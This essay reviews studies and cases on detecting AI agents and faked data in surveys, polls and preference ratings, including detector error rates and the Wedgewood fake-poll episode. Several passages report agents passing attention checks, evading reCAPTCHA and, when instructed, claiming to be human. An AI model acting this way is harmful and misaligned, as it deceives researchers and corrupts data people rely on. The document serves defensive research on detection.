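Many of the 15 questions were about uncommon things, so an honest person would rarely say yes to ten of them. By this measure, the trap questions did about as well as the prescreen while removing far fewer respondents.

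Voter-file matching made the data worse. About half the respondents declined to give their name and address, and the method discarded them. Only 3 percent of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Some of the bad respondents also supplied details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

Trump narrowly won the popular vote, and all three filters moved the election estimate further from that result. Careless respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which happened to offset a shortage of genuine Trump voters in the sample. A pollster who judged the filters only by the election result would have kept the careless respondents.

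### Tests designed for machines

Trap questions catch people who click yes without reading, but an agent reads every question. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) sent agents through a test survey 600 times, using three AI models small enough to run on a single computer. All three passed the attention checks on the text and image pages every time.

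*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared seven tests on 125 people and five agents, with each agent taking the survey 25 times. The last column below shows what the tests' error rates would give in a survey of 1,000 respondents, 10 of them agents.

| Test | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | People flagged among 1,000 respondents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prolific's own detector | 100% | 0% | 0 |
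| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% | 40 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 69 |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 287 |
| Questions few people can answer | 47% | 31% | 307 |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% | 149 |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 139 |

The visual illusions caught every agent, but a researcher who relied on them would remove 287 people along with 10 agents. Mouse tracking would remove 40 people and 9 agents. It works much better where agents are common. If 16 percent of respondents were agents, the share Retraction Watch reported for Mechanical Turk (MTurk), it would flag about 150 agents and 34 people.

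Prolific's detector came first in Prolific's own test, for which Gordon chose people with the highest approval ratings on the company's panel. It could still wrongly flag about 2 percent of people, or about 20 in the survey of 1,000.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. reCAPTCHA flagged two agents in every run and three in none, while Cloudflare's detection service never flagged any. The free and commercial agents tended to fail different checks, so a researcher would need several.

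Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated the agents from 3,242 people on Prolific more clearly than timing or ratings did. But they compared group averages, so their result doesn't show that a researcher could tell whether a single answer came from a person or an agent. The earlier study, in which text detectors did little better than chance, suggests that this is hard. Written answers may be more useful for noticing when a whole batch of responses looks wrong.

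Three of the nine agents ran on the researchers' own computer, with no fee per survey. Running agents this way still requires paying for hardware and for maintaining accounts on a panel, but having no fee per survey weakens the argument that agents are too expensive to be a threat.

### Asking the agent

Researchers can also ask respondents not to use AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found that suspected AI use on Prolific fell from 4 of 50 participants to none after such a request, though the drop could easily be chance.

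The request worked better on commercial agents. In February 2026, the researchers had three of them attempt versions of the survey, for a total of 270 attempts. Google's agent refused every time. When the survey asked for answers from people only, Anthropic's agent also refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts.

The agents completed 63 surveys and admitted using AI in 61. All 150 people who took the survey on Prolific denied using it, including five the researchers suspected because they had copied and pasted. A direct question may therefore catch agents more often than people who use chatbots, as long as nobody has told the agent to lie. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to identify as human, and only one of the nine regularly admitted using AI.

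On MTurk, roughly 28 percent of participants were suspected of using AI when copy and paste was blocked, compared with 84 percent when it wasn't. But with the block, 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, apparently because some people who couldn't use a chatbot didn't bother to answer properly.

### Who tests the detectors?

Resemble AI tested six rival bot detectors and reported that they caught 3.1 to 14.8 percent of disguised agents, while its own caught at least 98.8 percent. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that the company gave neither a sample size nor the rate at which people were wrongly flagged. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the detector distinguishes agents from people, since one that flagged every visitor would also catch every agent.

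CloudResearch and a team at MIT have designed a fairer test, a contest described in *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026). The MIT team mixes survey responses from 500 people with 500 attempts by an agent. Detection companies classify the responses without knowing which are which, and MIT publishes how many of the agent's responses each company caught and how many people it wrongly flagged. Advertising's auditors have no comparable record of which live traffic comes from bots.

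Paris's July 2026 slides contain no results. They suggest that if nobody wins the $50,000 prize, bots are detectable and the panic was overblown. That conclusion would be too generous, because someone who can beat a panel's filter may earn more by keeping quiet than by claiming the prize. CloudResearch also supplies the human respondents and makes one of the detectors, so it matters a great deal that MIT controls the answers.

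### Six practices, three kinds of data

| Advertising's practice | Usage data | Surveys | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the undecided share | Count accounts the company can't classify | Count respondents who sent too little data to judge | Label ratings whose origin is unclear |
| Share lists | Exchange the addresses and keys of known agents | Exchange details of accounts closed for fraud | Exchange details of raters caught using bots |
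| Correct later | Restate old totals | Recalculate and republish | Recalculate rankings and, if necessary, retrain |
| Authenticate the source | Compare totals with outside records | Have the panel confirm each survey | Get rating records from the original platform |
| Allow outside audits | Let an auditor examine random accounts | Plant agents among respondents | Plant agents among raters |
| Give refunds | Rarely possible, since few buyers pay per user | Refund or replace responses | Refund ratings, though not the training |

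Reporting the undecided share is the easiest of these to copy. Pew's voter-file test shows what can happen when researchers treat everyone they can't verify as fake. In the survey that blocked pasting, 7 of 51 participants sent no keystroke data. Some may have disabled the recording, but a technical fault could also explain the missing data.

The arithmetic for unjudged survey responses is the same as for unjudged ad impressions. If a researcher can judge 900 of 1,000 responses and correctly flags 27 as coming from machines, the machine share of the whole survey could be anywhere from 2.7 to 12.7 percent.

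An AI company could also report its number of human accounts as a range. If 90 million of its 100 million accounts clearly belonged to people, 4 million clearly belonged to programs, and the rest were uncertain, it could report 90 to 96 million human accounts. A developer with doubtful ratings could train its reward model twice, with and without them, and check whether the two models rank answers differently.

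Shared lists are riskier outside advertising, because a list of banned survey takers would name people, while advertising's lists mostly name bots and data centres. If one panel banned a worker by mistake, that worker could lose income on every panel. *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends that platforms make misconduct easier to report and stop banned users from opening new accounts. If panels also exchange names, workers will need a way to appeal, as publishers have when a vendor marks their traffic invalid.

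Usage data is a better place to start, because AI companies could exchange the signing keys of self-identifying agents without naming any customers.

### How raw data exposed Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 and published polls of several close races in the US midterm elections. The New York Times, Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin and other sites that average polls used its figures. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that before using them, the Times asked who ran the company, how it found and weighted its respondents, and who funded it, and that Wedgewood answered.

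FiftyPlusOne, another site that averages polls, had also questioned the company and confirmed that one of the people it named had worked in polling. Then, in October, a source supplied evidence that the polls might be fake. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe the investigation:

1. FiftyPlusOne asked for the raw data from Wedgewood's latest poll, on the Senate race in Mississippi. Wedgewood sent a file.
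2. Wedgewood said it had found its respondents through a survey platform called Pollfish. FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews about the same race.
3. FiftyPlusOne compared the identification numbers in the two files. Wedgewood's didn't follow the platform's pattern, which Pollfish confirmed and which also appeared in a third pollster's data.
4. FiftyPlusOne sent Wedgewood its questions on October 20. The same day, Wedgewood admitted that it had invented nearly all its data, supposedly as an experiment.

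There was no survey, so the fraud didn't need AI agents to answer one. It is closer to Methbot's fake websites than to Methbot's fake visitors. Wedgewood could answer questions about its methods because anyone with some experience can describe a poll, but inventing records that matched somebody else's was much harder.

The next forger may copy the records more carefully, so it would be safer to have the platform confirm the survey. A panel could publish the dates and number of interviews for each survey, and readers could look them up much as ad buyers look up a seller in ads.txt. FiftyPlusOne needed a tip and $900 to check one poll.

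Even then, readers would know only that the interviews took place. Radcliffe and colleagues thought their own Pollfish data looked poor, and a genuine file could still be full of agents' answers. A developer that buys ratings through a chain of suppliers has the same problem. It should get its records from the platform where the raters worked, but it would still have to test the raters.

### Corrections travel slowly

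Several sites removed Wedgewood's polls after the admission, and Decision Desk HQ alone deleted 17, but the figures had already spread to AI answers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) examined 151,872 answers that seven AI and search services gave to voters' questions between July 24 and October 20. It found Wedgewood's figures in 869 answers covering 15 races. Most of these answers cited sites that average polls. The data end on the day of the admission, so they don't show how quickly the services corrected their answers.

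Some of the harm could not be corrected in October because Michigan's primary was over. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate there, said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in June put her in single digits, and she left the race before the primary. She may also have had other difficulties.

Excluding a doubtful pollster from polling averages is also only a partial defence. In August, Median Strategies admitted inventing polls that the best-known averages had mostly left out. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, had already cited one of them as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum, according to AP's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (2026).

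Reviewing old data when a vendor discovers a new kind of bot, as advertising does, would still help. Researchers could keep the keystroke and browser records from each survey, run better detectors on them later and publish a corrected result. They would have to tell respondents that their personal data would be stored for longer, and set a date for deleting it.

### Refunds from the company that runs the filter

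Prolific has brought refunds to survey research. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers who turn on its bot detector receive credits worth twice the cost of any response it flags. If responses cost $2 each and the detector flags 10, the researcher receives $40 in credits, enough to replace those 10 and buy 10 more.

Prolific's refund covers only the agents its own detector catches, so researchers receive nothing for those that get past it. Paying double also gives Prolific conflicting incentives, since it can save money either by keeping agents out of the panel or by flagging fewer of them. An independent test of the detector would help researchers tell which it is doing.

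The guarantee doesn't cover a person who gets help from a chatbot. Prolific has a separate detector for written answers, but Sehgal and colleagues found that half of the AI-assisted submissions involved fixed-choice or similarly limited answers, which that detector doesn't examine.

Refunds also make it harder to keep the filter secret. An advertising vendor can let a bot receive an ad and delete the impression later. A survey panel can let a suspected agent finish the survey, but if the panel then refuses to pay, the account's owner learns that the agent was detected, and if it pays to keep the filter secret, it rewards the fraud.

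### Checking who the person is

Identity checks are good at stopping one person from running many accounts, but they don't show who wrote the answers. Prolific says it verifies members' identity documents to a "bank-grade" standard, yet most of the weekly ChatGPT users whom Sehgal and colleagues studied there had used it on a study at least once. They did so rarely, so it still makes sense to use verified panels while continuing to test them.

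Checks also cost money and exclude respondents. In Pew's test, only 3,977 of the 11,114 respondents matched a voter record. At that rate, a pollster who wanted 1,000 matched respondents would need about 2,800 interviews, which at Pollfish's price of $1.50 each would cost $4,200 instead of $1,500. The matched respondents would also be unusual, because they would all be in the database and willing to give a stranger their address. That would be a serious problem for a survey about privacy or immigration.

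Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to protect privacy better. They are digital tokens that show the holder is a real person who hasn't already taken part, and they can work like this:

1. An issuer checks once that somebody is a person without an existing credential. The World project, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, does this by photographing people's irises.
2. The person's phone stores a secret that proves the check took place.
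3. When the person opens a survey, the phone produces a code that is valid only for that survey. A second attempt produces the same code, so the survey can reject it. Another survey gets a different code, so the two can't easily link their records.

The survey company doesn't need to know respondents' names, but everyone has to trust the issuer, and people who lack a suitable phone or refuse an iris scan can't take part. The holder can also lend the phone to somebody else or let an agent use it. An attacker who wanted 50 false responses would have to find 50 willing people instead of opening 50 accounts. That is harder, though click farms already hire people in large groups.

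This would be an excessive way to measure usage. A company could instead ask a random sample of its users for proof, but if half refused, as in Pew's survey, it would be unable to classify half the sample.

Probability panels already keep out most false accounts. Pew invites people to its panel by post, and members can't take surveys repeatedly for money, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). They would therefore earn little by having a chatbot answer the questions.

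Recruiting by post is slow and expensive, and it can't easily supply a thousand nurses or speakers of a rare language within days. Researchers can combine it with opt-in recruitment. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, from the survey firm SSRS, describes using a probability sample to find bad responses in an opt-in sample. Developers could adapt this for preference data by having a small group of supervised raters repeat some of the crowd's comparisons. If the crowd prefers long answers much more often than the supervised group does, the developer has a reason to check whether some of the crowd are using chatbots.

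### Where the comparison fails

Surveys collect very little data by advertising's standards. A vendor that sees billions of impressions can follow a device across thousands of websites and learn how it normally behaves, whereas a researcher may see each respondent once, for eight minutes. Researchers depend heavily on panel companies because those companies have longer records.

Filtering mistakes also do more damage in small samples. If a faulty filter removes 1 percent of the human impressions from an advertiser's 100 million, the advertiser will hardly notice. A survey of 1,000 people may include only 20 who have had a rare disease, and wrongly removing four of them would cut the estimate by a fifth. Advertising's threshold of 5 percent for a material error is therefore far too loose for many surveys, especially those about rare behaviour.

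An advertiser can get its money back for a false impression, but a refund can't remove what a model has learned from false ratings. If a developer pays 50 cents each for 10,000 ratings and 3,000 turn out to be false, the supplier can return $1,500. The developer still has to retrain the model, and its customers may have used the faulty one for months. Preference data therefore needs most of its checking before training begins, whereas advertising relies on correcting for false impressions after ads are delivered.

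The greatest difference from advertising is that some agents belong in an AI company's data. Advertisers want impressions from people, so it makes sense for them to remove all machine traffic. An AI company should keep its customers' agents in its records but count them separately, so that regulators can find the number of people and engineers the number of requests.

Using an agent may be legitimate even in a survey. Somebody who can't use a mouse might choose the answers and have an agent fill in the form. A browser test would flag the response, although every opinion in it came from the person. Researchers could ask respondents whether they used an agent and whether they chose the answers themselves. People can lie about both, but researchers who don't ask will also lose valid responses from people who would have told the truth.
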